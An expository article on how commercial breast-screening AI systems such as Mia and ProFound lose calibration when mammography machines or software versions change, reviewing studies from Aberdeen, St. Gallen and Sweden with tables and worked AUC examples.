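Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. Kheiron preset the threshold at 0.1117 (de Vries's team cites a preprint of the seven-site evaluation for this value). At that threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the human readers had recalled 5.0%. About one in 61 of the flagged women had a cancer that screening found. Sensitivity was 97.3%. Specificity was 52.7%, compared with 89.2% in Leeds, the Hologic centre in the seven-site evaluation.

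The AUC was nevertheless 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 0.96). Mia was ranking the examinations well, but its scores were far too high for the threshold. If healthy women's scores follow a normal distribution, as in the worked example, a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations would increase the false-positive rate from the Leeds level to the Aberdeen level. The AUC counts only cancers that the human readers found at screening, so it provides little information about how Mia ranked the ones they missed.

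### Four machines, four jumps

Kheiron then calculated a threshold for Aberdeen, 0.2938, from local examinations with known outcomes. The team applied it and plotted each machine's monthly flag rate. The rate jumped on four of the five machines, at different times, although nobody had changed the AI system. According to the image headers, each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version.

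| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly flag rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

This is unusually good evidence of acquisition shift. The team estimates that one machine got the new software in September 2016 and the other three in February, March and May 2019. A change in the women or in the readers' habits would not explain why the flag rate jumped on one machine in 2016 and on the others more than two years later. The human readers did about as well after the upgrade as before, so the new images were not noticeably worse.

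A threefold rise corresponds to an upward shift of roughly 0.7 standard deviations in healthy women's scores, close to the 0.8 in the worked example.

Aberdeen used both software versions for about two and a half years. With one threshold for the whole centre, a woman's chance of being flagged depended heavily on which machine took her mammogram. But only 10,256 of the 55,916 examinations came after an upgrade, so at a threshold of 0.2938 the centre's overall flag rate would have been around 14% or 15%. Anyone who looked only at that rate might have thought the calibration had worked.

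The share of post-upgrade images is also too small for the upgrade to explain most of the original failure. Even if Mia had flagged all 10,256 of those examinations at the preset threshold, it must still have flagged at least 36% of the examinations taken with version 1.7, so something had already raised the scores in Aberdeen before the upgrade to version 1.8.

### Two thresholds and the data behind them

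For the first local threshold, de Vries's team gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations. They came from 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 whose next screen three years later had been clear, and 8,000 without cancer so far but also without that confirmation. The company used the confirmed cases to find the threshold t at which sensitivity and specificity were as nearly equal as possible:

t = the value that minimises |sensitivity(t) − specificity(t)|

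This rule gives equal weight to missing 10% of cancers and flagging 10% of healthy women, although fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. It also largely determines how many women Mia will flag. With an AUC of 0.95 and the normal curves of the worked example, sensitivity and specificity are equal at about 88%, so Mia would flag about 13% of women even if it were perfectly calibrated.

After discovering the jumps, the team split the data by software version. The pre-upgrade set had 9,672 examinations, 118 of them with cancer, and its threshold was 0.2712. The post-upgrade set had too few cancers, so the team added 35 from the machine that had switched in 2016, which brought the total to 97 in 6,341 examinations. The team also had to count women as healthy without waiting for their next screen. This probably did little harm, since only about three women in a thousand had an interval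 cancer. The post-upgrade threshold was 0.4319, almost four times the preset one.

A sensitivity of 90% measured on only 97 cancers has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. At Aberdeen's detection rate of 8 per 1,000, finding that many cancers takes about 12,000 examinations, which is eight months' work for all five machines together. Hologic's archive has notes for six software versions over roughly five years. A centre that installed each of them and recalibrated this way would spend much of its time waiting for enough cancers to be diagnosed. This is one reason for the interest in corrections that need no diagnoses.

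The team tested the two new thresholds on the 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them:

| | Share flagged or recalled | Sensitivity | Specificity | Screen-detected cancers found, of 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 98.3% | 52.1% | 298 |
| Mia, new thresholds | 13.0% | 91.4% | 87.6% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 86.1% | 95.2% | 261 |

The new thresholds removed 16,033 flags but missed 21 more cancers. That is a sensible trade-off in a screening programme, but the resulting rate of 13.0% is still more than twice the first reader's and above the 9% limit in UK standards for recalls after double reading. De Vries and colleagues conclude that Mia would work best in combination with human readers, as Kheiron also recommends.

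Mia also flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers (34.1%), but flagging 13.0% of women at random would have caught about 18. For 15 of the 47, expert readers could not see a lesion on the screening images even when they knew that the woman had developed cancer, so a second look prompted by Mia might not have led to a recall.

It is less clear whether the upgrade also made Mia's ranking worse, because the paper gives only one AUC for both versions together. The best clue is the machine that switched in 2016, since almost all of its images came after the upgrade. With the new threshold, Mia's specificity on that machine was 87.3%, similar to the others, but it flagged only 26 of 31 cancers (83.9%), compared with 251 of 272 (92.3%) on the other four machines. With so few cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the 83.9% runs from 66% to 94%. A large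 decline in ranking performance looks unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

### What "tested on Hologic" left out

In its summary of the large multi-site study, Kheiron (2021) advertised consistent performance across four manufacturers of mammography machines, including Hologic. Mia had also been trained on Hologic images. But according to de Vries's team, nobody had evaluated Mia on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions before. Kheiron had calibrated it on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. So the Hologic images from Leeds evidently didn't come from the Selenia Dimensions, and most likely came from the Lorad Selenia.

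The advertised result was genuine, but it did not apply to the machines in Aberdeen. Knowing the manufacturer, or even the model, of the machines used in a test is not enough to tell whether its threshold will work elsewhere. All five Aberdeen machines were Selenia Dimensions, but they needed two thresholds. Mackenzie and colleagues found seven software versions on that model in the UK within about a year, so a buyer would have to ask about the software as well as the model.

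The evidence that the change of mammography machine caused the original failure is weaker than the evidence about the upgrade. Aberdeen had no Lorad Selenia for comparison, and the women screened there, the way staff positioned them or the processing settings may have contributed. De Vries and colleagues want someone to check Kheiron's thresholds at another centre with the same machine model and software.

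Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI system also flagged many more women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions than on the Lorad Selenia. This is some evidence that the mammography machine model was responsible. It also suggests that the problem was not specific to Mia, since an unrelated company's product showed a change in the same direction.

Even with the new thresholds matched to their software, the flag rate varied between machines of the same model, from 11.9% on one machine to 15.5% on the mobile unit, which is more than chance would explain. The machines may have served somewhat different groups of women. Differences of this size complicate planning the readers' workload, but they are small compared with a threefold jump.

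### Which version caused the jump?

Mackenzie and colleagues attribute the Aberdeen jump to Hologic's version 1.10.0.412, whereas de Vries and colleagues report an upgrade from 1.7 to 1.8. The dates fit the upgrade to 1.8 better. One Aberdeen machine was upgraded in about September 2016, but Hologic's archive of release notes starts with version 1.9.1, in June 2018, and version 1.10 presumably came later. Mackenzie and colleagues also found that one release of version 1.8 had been in use for ten years by 2024, so it was available in 2016.

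The audit team may have confused the upgrade with a later one, because the Aberdeen machines were running version 1.10 by 2023. If so, the changes in 1.10.0.412 do not explain the jump.

The cause remains unknown. De Vries and colleagues say only that version 1.8 brought several enhancements that may affect the images. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a study in which an upgrade changed the sharpness in a way people could hardly see, and the AI system's recalls rose about fourfold. This is probably the Aberdeen case, and sharpening is a plausible cause, but it needs confirmation given the confusion over the version.

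The headers would not have given much warning either. In the audit's sample, Hologic's processing field grew from 51 entries in the 1.6 versions to 122 in the 1.7 versions, but only to 125 in the group that starts with 1.8. A centre that monitored this field would have noticed a change, but it could not have predicted from a few extra entries that the flag rate would triple.

### GEMINI: using Mia on patients

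The same centre later used a newer version, Mia 3, in live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports the results for 10,889 women whose mammograms the centre read between February and October 2023.

Mia 3 comes with six preset operating points, each with its own threshold. GEMINI used four of them, which the team had tuned on the retrospective Aberdeen data. By 2023, however, the machines had been upgraded to software version 1.10. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this. The team therefore kept the thresholds tuned on the older images and paused all changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study.

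Lip, Philip and colleagues report in *Experience of mammography AI in a UK screening centre* that the centre also took the precaution of first running the software in shadow mode, where it scores examinations but does not influence care. GEMINI's evaluation plan required a validation report before the launch, an interim analysis, and a safety review in the first one to four months. It also provided for a log of every examination's raw score and the machine details from the header. The log was a special arrangement, because Mia normally gives only a yes-or-no recommendation on whether to recall the woman. A centre with the standard product could see a jump in its flag rate, but it could not work out from those recommendations where to set the threshold.

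At the main threshold, Mia flagged 14.6% of examinations, up from 13.0% in the retrospective study. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is more than sampling error. The GEMINI team suggests ordinary variation in flag rates or the change to version 1.10, and the new version of Mia may also have contributed. If version 1.10 had made scores three times as likely to cross the threshold, thresholds set on older images should have failed badly here. The small size of the rise is therefore another reason to doubt the audit's attribution, though a weak one because Mia had changed too.

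Two human readers judged every examination as usual, without seeing Mia's result. Senior readers reviewed an examination only if the first two decided against recall but Mia had flagged it, and they could see the regions Mia had marked as suspicious. These reviews covered 12.4% of all examinations and led to 55 recalls, compared with about 10% and 38 recalls in the plan. Lip and colleagues estimated the extra work at about two assessment places a week.

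Seven of the 11 cancers found this way were invasive. Human readers had already considered four of the 11 women at arbitration and decided not to recall them. The senior readers dismissed most flags quickly, spending 30 seconds or less on 63% of the reviews. In 54% of the cases they dismissed, the suspicious area had not changed notably since the woman's previous mammogram. Mia does not take previous mammograms into account.

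The team also simulated a way to save work, in which Mia replaces the second reader whenever neither Mia nor the first reader flags a woman for recall. The simulation used a lower threshold, so that Mia flagged more women and fewer were left to a single human reader. Combined with the live extra reviews, this would have raised the number of cancers found from 106 to 117, an increase of 10.4% (90% confidence interval 5.5% to 16.3%). The recall rate would have stayed about the same. Human reading would have fallen by 31% if one senior reader did each extra review, and by 19% if three did.

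The choice of threshold affected the results even within this one study. At the threshold the team chose for replacing second readers, the simulation on its own missed none of the 106 cancers that routine double reading had found. At the next higher threshold, it missed one.

These results are good but have some gaps. Mia never received the images of 4,992 women because a computer session timed out after half an hour of inactivity. Their recall and cancer detection rates were similar to everyone else's, so the loss probably did not bias the results. Mia's exclusion rules removed another 1,260 examinations. The paper also appeared before the three-year follow-up for interval cancers was complete.

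GEMINI is also weak evidence about how the workflow would cope with a software upgrade, because the team had deliberately ruled one out. If an upgrade had tripled the flag rate, the senior readers would have faced more than 4,000 extra reviews instead of 1,345, and someone would have noticed within days. A fall in the scores would be harder to spot and more dangerous. It would reduce the extra reviews and save more second readings, which would look like an improvement, but some women with cancers that only the second reader would have caught would get a clear result.

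## Three machine models in St. Gallen

New thresholds brought the AI system back to a usable level in Aberdeen, where all the machines were the same model. A screening programme in eastern Switzerland also tried new thresholds, on machines from three manufacturers, but they only partly worked for one manufacturer's machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,673 examinations of women aged 50 to 69 who attended six screening sites in the canton of St. Gallen in 2022 and 2023.

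Each site used one machine model at a time: the Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, the Philips MicroDose L50 or the GE Senographe Pristina. Two radiologists read every examination. If either saw something abnormal, which happened in 6.3% of cases, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. The programme recalled 3.1% of women and found 115 cancers. Another 15 women were diagnosed with interval cancer within a year.

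The team then ran the stored images through ProFound AI 3.1, a commercial AI system from iCAD that scores each examination from 0 to 100. The team did not originally plan to compare machines. *Optimal utilization of an AI diagnostic software in a mammography screening program*, a conference abstract by Blum, Geissler and colleagues, proposed finding one optimal threshold for the whole programme and did not mention machines. The AI system was licensed for all three models, and at first neither the programme nor its radiologists knew that its scores differed between models.

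At another site, the AI system could not process the machine's images until September 2023, so the team excluded all 4,256 examinations from that site. The problem with the Philips machines was harder to notice, because the system produced a score for nearly every woman and no individual score looked wrong.

### Lower scores on Philips images

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
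| Screen-detected cancers | 62 | 33 | 20 |
| Interval cancers within a year | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Adjusted mean score, all examinations | 16.6 | 6.4 | 15.8 |

The adjusted means come from a regression that controlled for breast density, age, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether the woman was attending for the first time. Philips examinations still scored about 10 points lower than the others, so a population shift is an unlikely explanation. The average age was between 58 and 59 for all three models. Dense breasts were most common among the women with GE images, whose scores were close to those for Siemens images.

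The regression cannot fully separate the effect of the machine from that of the site, since staff at the Philips sites may have positioned women differently. One site changed its machine during the study. Comparing that site's scores before and after the change would be a better test, but the article's main text does not include this comparison.

The median score for all examinations was 7 points lower on Philips than on Siemens, and the median for cancers was 47 points lower. Both Philips medians were roughly a third of the Siemens medians, so the drop looks proportional rather than fixed. More than half of the Philips examinations scored 3 or less. A proportional drop alone would keep the examinations in the same order and require only a lower threshold, but the medians don't show whether the ranking also got worse.

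### One threshold, then three

To choose a threshold, Blum and colleagues used the Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

They calculated J at each possible threshold and chose the threshold with the highest J, first for all the examinations together and then for each machine model. The sensitivities include both screen-detected and interval cancers.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
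|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Examinations flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 16 | 30 | |
| Examinations flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% | 87.7% |

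With the single threshold, the AI system missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips images, but only 4 of the 82 on images from the other two machine models. This gap was not visible in the overall results. Across all six sites, the AI system would have found 4.81 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.07 for the radiologists, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). A reader who saw only the totals could have concluded that the AI system was nearly as good as double reading.

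Separate thresholds reduced flags by almost a third, or about 1,300 examinations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the Siemens machines, where the higher threshold removed about 1,250 flags but caused the AI to miss two more cancers. On the Philips machines, the lower threshold added about 200 flags and allowed the AI to find four more cancers. The AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers that the radiologists had found there.

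With interval cancers included, the AI system flagged 27 cancers on Philips images, while the radiologists had found 33. On Siemens images it flagged 65, and the radiologists had found 62. Blum and colleagues conclude that the system performed poorly on images from the Philips model even with a threshold specific to that model.

### Did the ranking get worse?

Some of the low sensitivity on Philips images comes from using the Youden index to set thresholds. Like Kheiron's rule in Aberdeen, the index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but the resulting balance between them can differ for each machine model. The threshold for Philips images was strict, with 8.0% false positives, compared with 12.4% on Siemens and 16.9% on GE. A centre could lower the Philips threshold further and find more cancers.

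The published figures limit how much this could help. At a threshold of 16, sensitivity and specificity on Philips images add up to 169.1%, and by definition no other threshold gives a higher total in these data. If the centre accepted the same specificity as on Siemens images (87.6%), sensitivity could therefore be at most

169.1% − 87.6% = 81.5%

That means at most 28 of the 35 cancers (80.0%), compared with 87.8% on Siemens images. To match the Siemens sensitivity by finding 31 of the 35, the AI system would have to flag at least 20% of the women screened on Philips machines. In this sample, then, it ranked the Philips images somewhat less well than the Siemens images.

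We can be less sure that it would do so in a larger sample, because the difference between 28 out of 35 and 65 out of 74 could easily be due to chance. With the normal curves of the worked example, the results at the separate thresholds correspond to an AUC of about 0.94 on Philips images, only slightly below the 0.95 on images from the other two models.

The gap is wider for screen-detected cancers alone. Interval cancers are harder for an AI system to detect, and 12 of the 15 were in the Siemens group, which lowers the overall Siemens figure. Among screen-detected cancers, the AI system flagged 58 of 62 on Siemens images (94%). At the same specificity, it could have flagged at most 26 of 33 on Philips images (79%). If the AI system ranked images from both machine models equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 20 samples.

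But this comparison may be unfair to the AI system in a different way. The radiologists sent 8.2% of Philips examinations to the consensus conference, compared with 5.4% of Siemens ones. They may therefore have found subtle cancers on Philips images that they would have missed on Siemens images, giving the AI system harder cancers to detect. However, the cancers found on Philips images were no smaller, averaging 21 mm compared with 19 mm on Siemens images. Blum and colleagues have no clear explanation for the differences in the radiologists' results.

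The thresholds also look better than they should, because the team chose and tested them on the same examinations. It had too few cancers to set some aside for testing. A threshold that is optimal for one sample partly reflects chance features of that sample, and this matters more with 35 cancers than with 74. The Philips results would probably fall further than the Siemens results in new women. The team got similar results when it repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples, but these reuse the same women and so can't show how the thresholds would perform in others.

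The evidence for a threshold failure on the Philips model is strong. A moderate ranking failure also seems more likely than not, but 35 cancers are too few to be sure.

### Why the Philips model?

Blum and colleagues suspect that ProFound's developers trained it on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told Blum's team that the training set had about 6 million images from more than 100 sites in the United States and Europe, including Switzerland, mostly taken on Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has not published a detailed breakdown, so outsiders can't test the explanation. The set could include 100,000 Philips images or none.

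The hardware is also unusual in that it counts individual X-ray photons, takes account of their energy and rejects scatter, according to Philips' product page *MicroDose SI*, whereas the detectors described earlier build up an electric charge over the whole exposure. A network that had rarely seen images from this machine might respond weakly to both healthy tissue and tumours, which would fit the narrow range of scores. But Philips also has its own image processing, and the study cannot separate the effect of the processing from that of the hardware. Processing could matter a good deal, since standardising the grey levels recovered more than half of the sensitivity that Garrucho and colleagues' detection model had lost on Philips images.

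The radiologists had no obvious trouble with the Philips images, finding 33 of the 35 known cancers, a higher share than on Siemens. Generally poor image quality is therefore an unlikely cause, although follow-up was too short to reveal all the cancers they had missed.

### Short follow-up and no radiologists

The programme invites women every two years, but the team had complete data on interval cancers only for the first year after screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers from the same programme between 2010 and 2019, of which 44 (37%) appeared in the first year. If that share also applied in 2022 and 2023, about 25 more interval cancers were still to come, and the radiologists' sensitivity would fall from 88.5% to about 74%. The AI system's sensitivity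 would probably fall too. The comparison between machines would change only if the later cancers were spread unevenly across the machines, which is quite possible with such small numbers. Blum and colleagues point out that cancers diagnosed in the first year are more likely to be ones the radiologists could have seen.

The simulation also assumed that the AI system decided alone, so every woman it flagged was recalled and every cancer among them counted as found. This assumption favours the AI system, because 10 of its detections were interval cancers. Subelack and colleagues asked three radiologists to re-examine the screening images of their 119 cases. ProFound had given 55 of these a score of 25 or more, but the radiologists would have investigated only 27 of the 55. In practice, a consensus conference might therefore dismiss about half of the interval cancers that the AI system flags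 at a threshold near 23.

A conference would also dismiss most of the false positives, so the flag rates in the table indicate the conference's workload, not the number of women recalled. Even with separate thresholds, the AI system flagged twice as many examinations as the radiologists had sent to the conference. Blum and colleagues doubt that such a system would reduce the overall workload, particularly if the flagged cases are hard to interpret.

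### When the same score means different things

Separate thresholds are easy to calculate but awkward to use. The programme's software would have to identify which machine was used for each examination and apply the right threshold, and someone would have to update the thresholds whenever a site replaced its machine. If the scores were displayed, radiologists would also have to interpret them differently for each machine model, because the same radiologist reads images from all three.

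A score of 20, for example, is above the threshold on a Philips machine but well below it on a Siemens one. In the published results, about 200 Philips examinations scored from 16 to 22, and four of the women examined had cancer, or one in 50. About 1,250 Siemens examinations scored from 23 to 36, and only two of the women had cancer, or one in more than 600. The risk was roughly 12 times as high in the group with the lower scores. Six cancers are too few for a precise ratio, but a radiologist comparing scores from the two machines could not assume that a higher score meant a higher risk.

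This could lead to errors in both directions. A radiologist who notices a faint irregularity on a Philips image may be reassured by a score of 18 and dismiss the finding. One who is used to Philips scores may recall too many women with a score of 30 on a Siemens image. Blum and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already thinks. They did not test how radiologists reacted to the scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect could matter particularly for ProFound, because iCAD intends radiologists to use it while they read the images.

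The programme has since begun using ProFound in live screening. Subelack and colleagues describe it as a third reader after the two radiologists, with every examination that scores above 55 going to the consensus conference. The programme chose 55 from its past data so that the conference would discuss no more than 15% of all examinations. Subelack and colleagues mention no separate thresholds for different machines. In the data from 2022 and 2023, at least three quarters of the screen-detected cancers on Siemens images scored above 55, while three quarters of those on Philips images scored 45 or less. If the programme applies the same threshold to Philips images, the third reader will rarely help women screened on Philips machines. These women still have the usual double reading, so they are no worse off than before unless the radiologists see the low scores and read less carefully.

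Telling radiologists about the differences is the simplest precaution. Blum and colleagues also suggest that a programme could use the same machine model at every site, so that a single threshold would work. Replacing machines that still work is expensive, however, and a software upgrade could still make different thresholds necessary, as it did in Aberdeen.

Their most drastic option is to avoid using the AI system on a machine where it performs poorly. In St. Gallen, this would have left a quarter of the examinations in the study with ordinary double reading, without any benefit from AI. Few additional cancers would have been missed, given how well the radiologists did on Philips images. On the Siemens and GE machines together, the AI system with separate thresholds would have found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.85 for the radiologists, again assuming that every cancer the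 AI system flagged would have been found.

A different AI system might also work better on images from the Philips model. In June 2026, Blum presented a first comparison of two AI systems on data from the programme. The University of St. Gallen's *Advances and the Future of Breast Cancer Screening in Switzerland* (2026) reports that both could improve screening by acting as a second reader or sorting examinations by risk, but it gives no results by machine. A larger project, described in the University of St. Gallen's *The Optimal Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Swiss Mammography Screening Programmes*, will test several AI systems on women from eastern Switzerland until November 2027. If the other systems also give low scores to cancers on Philips images, the images are probably unusual in a way that affects AI systems generally. If only ProFound does, its training is the more likely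 cause.

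## Thresholds set on the wrong machines in Sweden

In St. Gallen, the team could choose thresholds using images from the machines the programme was using. A programme with new machines has no such images with known outcomes, so it may have to use a threshold set elsewhere. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately set thresholds on the wrong examinations to estimate the harm this can do.

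The study used VAI-B, a Swedish platform for testing commercial AI systems. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023) explain in *VAI-B* that the systems run in a closed cloud environment, where developers cannot see the images and hospitals cannot see the software. The study included 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of healthy women, from 2008 to April 2019. The Östergötland region used Philips machines, while Södermanland and Västmanland used GE. The three AI systems were Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel's MammoScreen. They appear in the results as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3, with no indication of which is which.

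The team counted an examination as a cancer if the woman was diagnosed within three years. As in the London study of Google's AI system, this includes many examinations from the screening round before the cancer was found, so the sensitivities below are low. The radiologists' sensitivity was 54%, compared with 93% when the team counted only cancers diagnosed within one year.

For each group of examinations, the team set the threshold at which an AI system would find as many cancers per 1,000 women as double reading. They then applied one group's threshold to another group.

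### Swapping the Philips and GE thresholds

The changes in this table are relative to a threshold set on the right manufacturer's images.

| | AI-1 | AI-2 | AI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philips threshold on GE images** | | | |
| Cancer detection rate | −30% | −13% | −33% |
| False positives | −78% | −39% | −70% |
| **GE threshold on Philips images** | | | |
| Cancer detection rate | +33% | +11% | +33% |
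| False positives | +442% | +63% | +436% |

With the Philips threshold, AI-1's sensitivity on GE images fell from 58% to 41%. With the GE threshold, its false positives on Philips images rose by 442%, from 42 to 226 per 1,000 examinations. The percentage is so large partly because the starting rate was low. The published interval of 437% to 447% is too narrow, because the team copied the healthy examinations many times to get a realistic share of cancers. Counting each examination once gives an interval of roughly 390% to 500%.

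AI-2 coped much better with the swap than the other two. Unfortunately, a buyer cannot tell from the paper which product it is.

Even when the team used the right threshold for each manufacturer, so that every AI system caught 58% of the cancers, the three systems had 136 to 153 false positives per 1,000 examinations on GE images, compared with 37 to 62 on Philips images. All three also had a significantly higher AUC on Philips images. A programme moving from Philips to GE could therefore restore its detection rate by recalibrating, but it would have many more false positives.

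As in Aberdeen, an AI system can still rank mammograms well when its threshold fails. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* reports that one system had almost the same AUC on images from two manufacturers (0.93 and 0.92), but at a threshold of 10 its sensitivity was 90.1% on one manufacturer's images and 81.8% on the other's.

Differences between the machines may not account for the whole gap in Sweden. Schurz and colleagues found that age and breast density were similar across the regions, but the cancers may have been harder to see in the GE group. That group had 5,049 cancer examinations from 3,692 women, so about 27% were additional examinations of women already counted. The Philips group had 2,723 from 2,327 women, or 15% additional examinations. Many of the additional examinations would be from the screening round before the diagnosis.

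This probably explains only some of the difference. With the same threshold for both manufacturers, AI-1 flagged 47% of the cancers on GE images and 67% on Philips images. Even if it had flagged none of the additional examinations, their uneven split between the two manufacturers would explain only about half of that gap.

### Age, density and examination year

Schurz and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer had by far the largest effect of the mismatches they tested. The comparison is not quite fair, because they applied the swapped thresholds only to the other manufacturer's images but applied a threshold set on women in their forties to everyone, including women in their forties. The next table shows the results of applying every threshold to the whole dataset, as a range across the three AI systems.

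| Examinations used to set the threshold | Cancer detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers on GE, healthy women on Philips | +12% to +20% | +59% to +137% |
| Cancers on Philips, healthy women on GE | −18% to −4% | −60% to −8% |
| Women aged 40–49 | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| The two densest of four breast categories | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
| Cancers from 2015–2019, healthy women from 2008–2012 | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
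| Cancers from 2008–2012, healthy women from 2015–2019 | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
| Everyone except the densest category | +6% to +7% | +27% to +35% |

The team's method sets the threshold using only how many cancers an AI system detects, so the healthy women have practically no influence on it. The first row therefore also shows what happens with a threshold set on GE images alone.

The last row is odd, because only about 3% of the examinations were in the densest category and leaving them out should hardly move a threshold. The likely explanation is how the team weighted the groups. The AI detects 54% of cancers at the threshold for the full dataset, but 58% of the cancers in most of the partial groups at the thresholds set for those groups. That difference alone would raise detection by about 7% and false positives by around 30%, so only changes beyond that are likely to be real effects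 of the mismatch. The swap between manufacturers is unaffected, because both of those thresholds were set at 58% detection.

On this fairer comparison, calibrating on women in their forties did at least as much harm as calibrating on GE images. But few programmes would calibrate only on women in their forties. A more realistic mistake would be to take a threshold from a programme for women aged 50 to 69 and use it in Sweden, which screens women from 40 to 74. This raised detection by 6% to 7% and false positives by 26% to 37%, about the same as leaving out the densest breasts, so the real effect was probably small. A complete change of manufacturer can happen whenever a region replaces its machines, so the manufacturer is the more important risk in practice, even if its effect is not always the largest in the simulations.

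Schurz and colleagues attribute the effect of examination year mainly to differences in machines and software versions. When they combined recent cancers with older healthy examinations, 41% of the cancer examinations came from Philips machines, compared with only 8 of the 7,266 healthy ones. Of the 1,157 cancer examinations from GE machines, 887 came from a newer model, the Senographe Pristina, which was used for none of the healthy examinations.

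The manufacturer alone cannot explain the fall in AUC. All three AI systems tended to score cancers higher on Philips images, so the surplus of cancers imaged on Philips machines should have raised the AUC. The Pristina or its software may have lowered the scores, or the later cancers may have been harder to see. The AUC also differed significantly between the two GE regions, whose machines mostly ran different software versions.

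### How mixing machines distorts the AUC

Examinations of healthy women hardly affect a threshold set to match a detection rate, but they strongly affect the AUC, which compares every cancer with every healthy examination. If the cancers and the healthy examinations come from different machines, the AUC partly measures the difference between the machines. Schurz and colleagues found that combining cancers from Philips sites with healthy women from GE sites raised the AUC, while the reverse combination lowered it.

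Suppose, for example, that on machine A, three healthy women score 10, 20 and 30, and three women with cancer score 25, 35 and 45. Machine B adds 10 points to every score. Each test below has nine pairs, each with one cancer examination and one healthy examination.

| Cancers from | Healthy women from | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| B | B | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
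| B | A | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| A | B | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |

The AI system is equally good on both machines, yet it looks perfect in one mixed test and mediocre in the other. A pooled test set contains all four kinds of pair. If p is the share of cancers that come from machine B, and q is the share of healthy examinations that do, the pooled AUC is

AUC = (1 − p)(1 − q) × AUC_AA + pq × AUC_BB + p(1 − q) × AUC_BA + (1 − p)q × AUC_AB

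where the first letter stands for the machine that imaged the cancers and the second for the one that imaged the healthy women. When machine B supplies half of each group, the pooled AUC is 0.86, slightly below the true figure for either machine. When it supplies 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy examinations, the AUC is 0.98. With those shares reversed, it is 0.71.

Even an AI system that cannot detect cancer at all can do well in such a test. If it gives every image from machine B a high score and every image from machine A a low one, its AUC is

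AUC = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

With 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy examinations from machine B, that comes to 0.90.

It is easy to create this kind of imbalance by accident, because the cancer cases in a research collection often come from hospitals that treat cancer, while the healthy women come from a screening centre. The Swedish study has a mild imbalance of this kind. Philips machines took 35% of the cancer examinations in the main dataset but only 20% of the healthy ones. In the complete set of examinations from 2017, the shares were 43% and 48%. The original selection described by Cossío and colleagues was also well balanced, with the Philips region supplying 42% of the cancer examinations and 41% of the healthy ones. The imbalance evidently arose later, when examinations dropped out or the team changed the selection.

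An AI system that scored images only by manufacturer, with Philips higher, would have an AUC of about 0.57 on the main dataset instead of 0.50. This probably makes the pooled AUCs slightly inaccurate, but it does not affect the separate results for Philips and GE. Evaluators can avoid the problem by comparing cancers only with healthy examinations from the same machine and then averaging the results.

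### Recognising where an image came from

Developers usually put all their images through the same preparation before training, which might be expected to remove the marks of different sources. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested this in July 2026 with three public datasets:

- 5,997 screening examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, of which 149 had suspicious findings
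- CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital mammograms from 1,775 patients with biopsy results
- CBIS-DDSM, an American collection of 1,644 cases on scanned film, also with biopsy results

The last two contain no normal screening examinations. The team made dense tissue bright in every image, rescaled each image's grey levels to run from 0 to 1, cropped it to the breast, blacked out the background and flipped the right breasts to face the same way as the left. It then trained a simple classifier on the output of a network that other researchers had trained on mammograms, leaving the network itself unchanged.

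When the task was to identify the source of an examination, the classifier was right at least 98.8% of the time for each dataset, with an average AUC of 0.9998. The sources could still be told apart almost perfectly after all the images had been prepared in the same way. Not all of the differences came from the machines. Scanned film has its own grain, and the datasets also differ in the women they include and the kinds of abnormality they show. A similar test with three modern digital machines at one centre would be harder and more relevant to screening.

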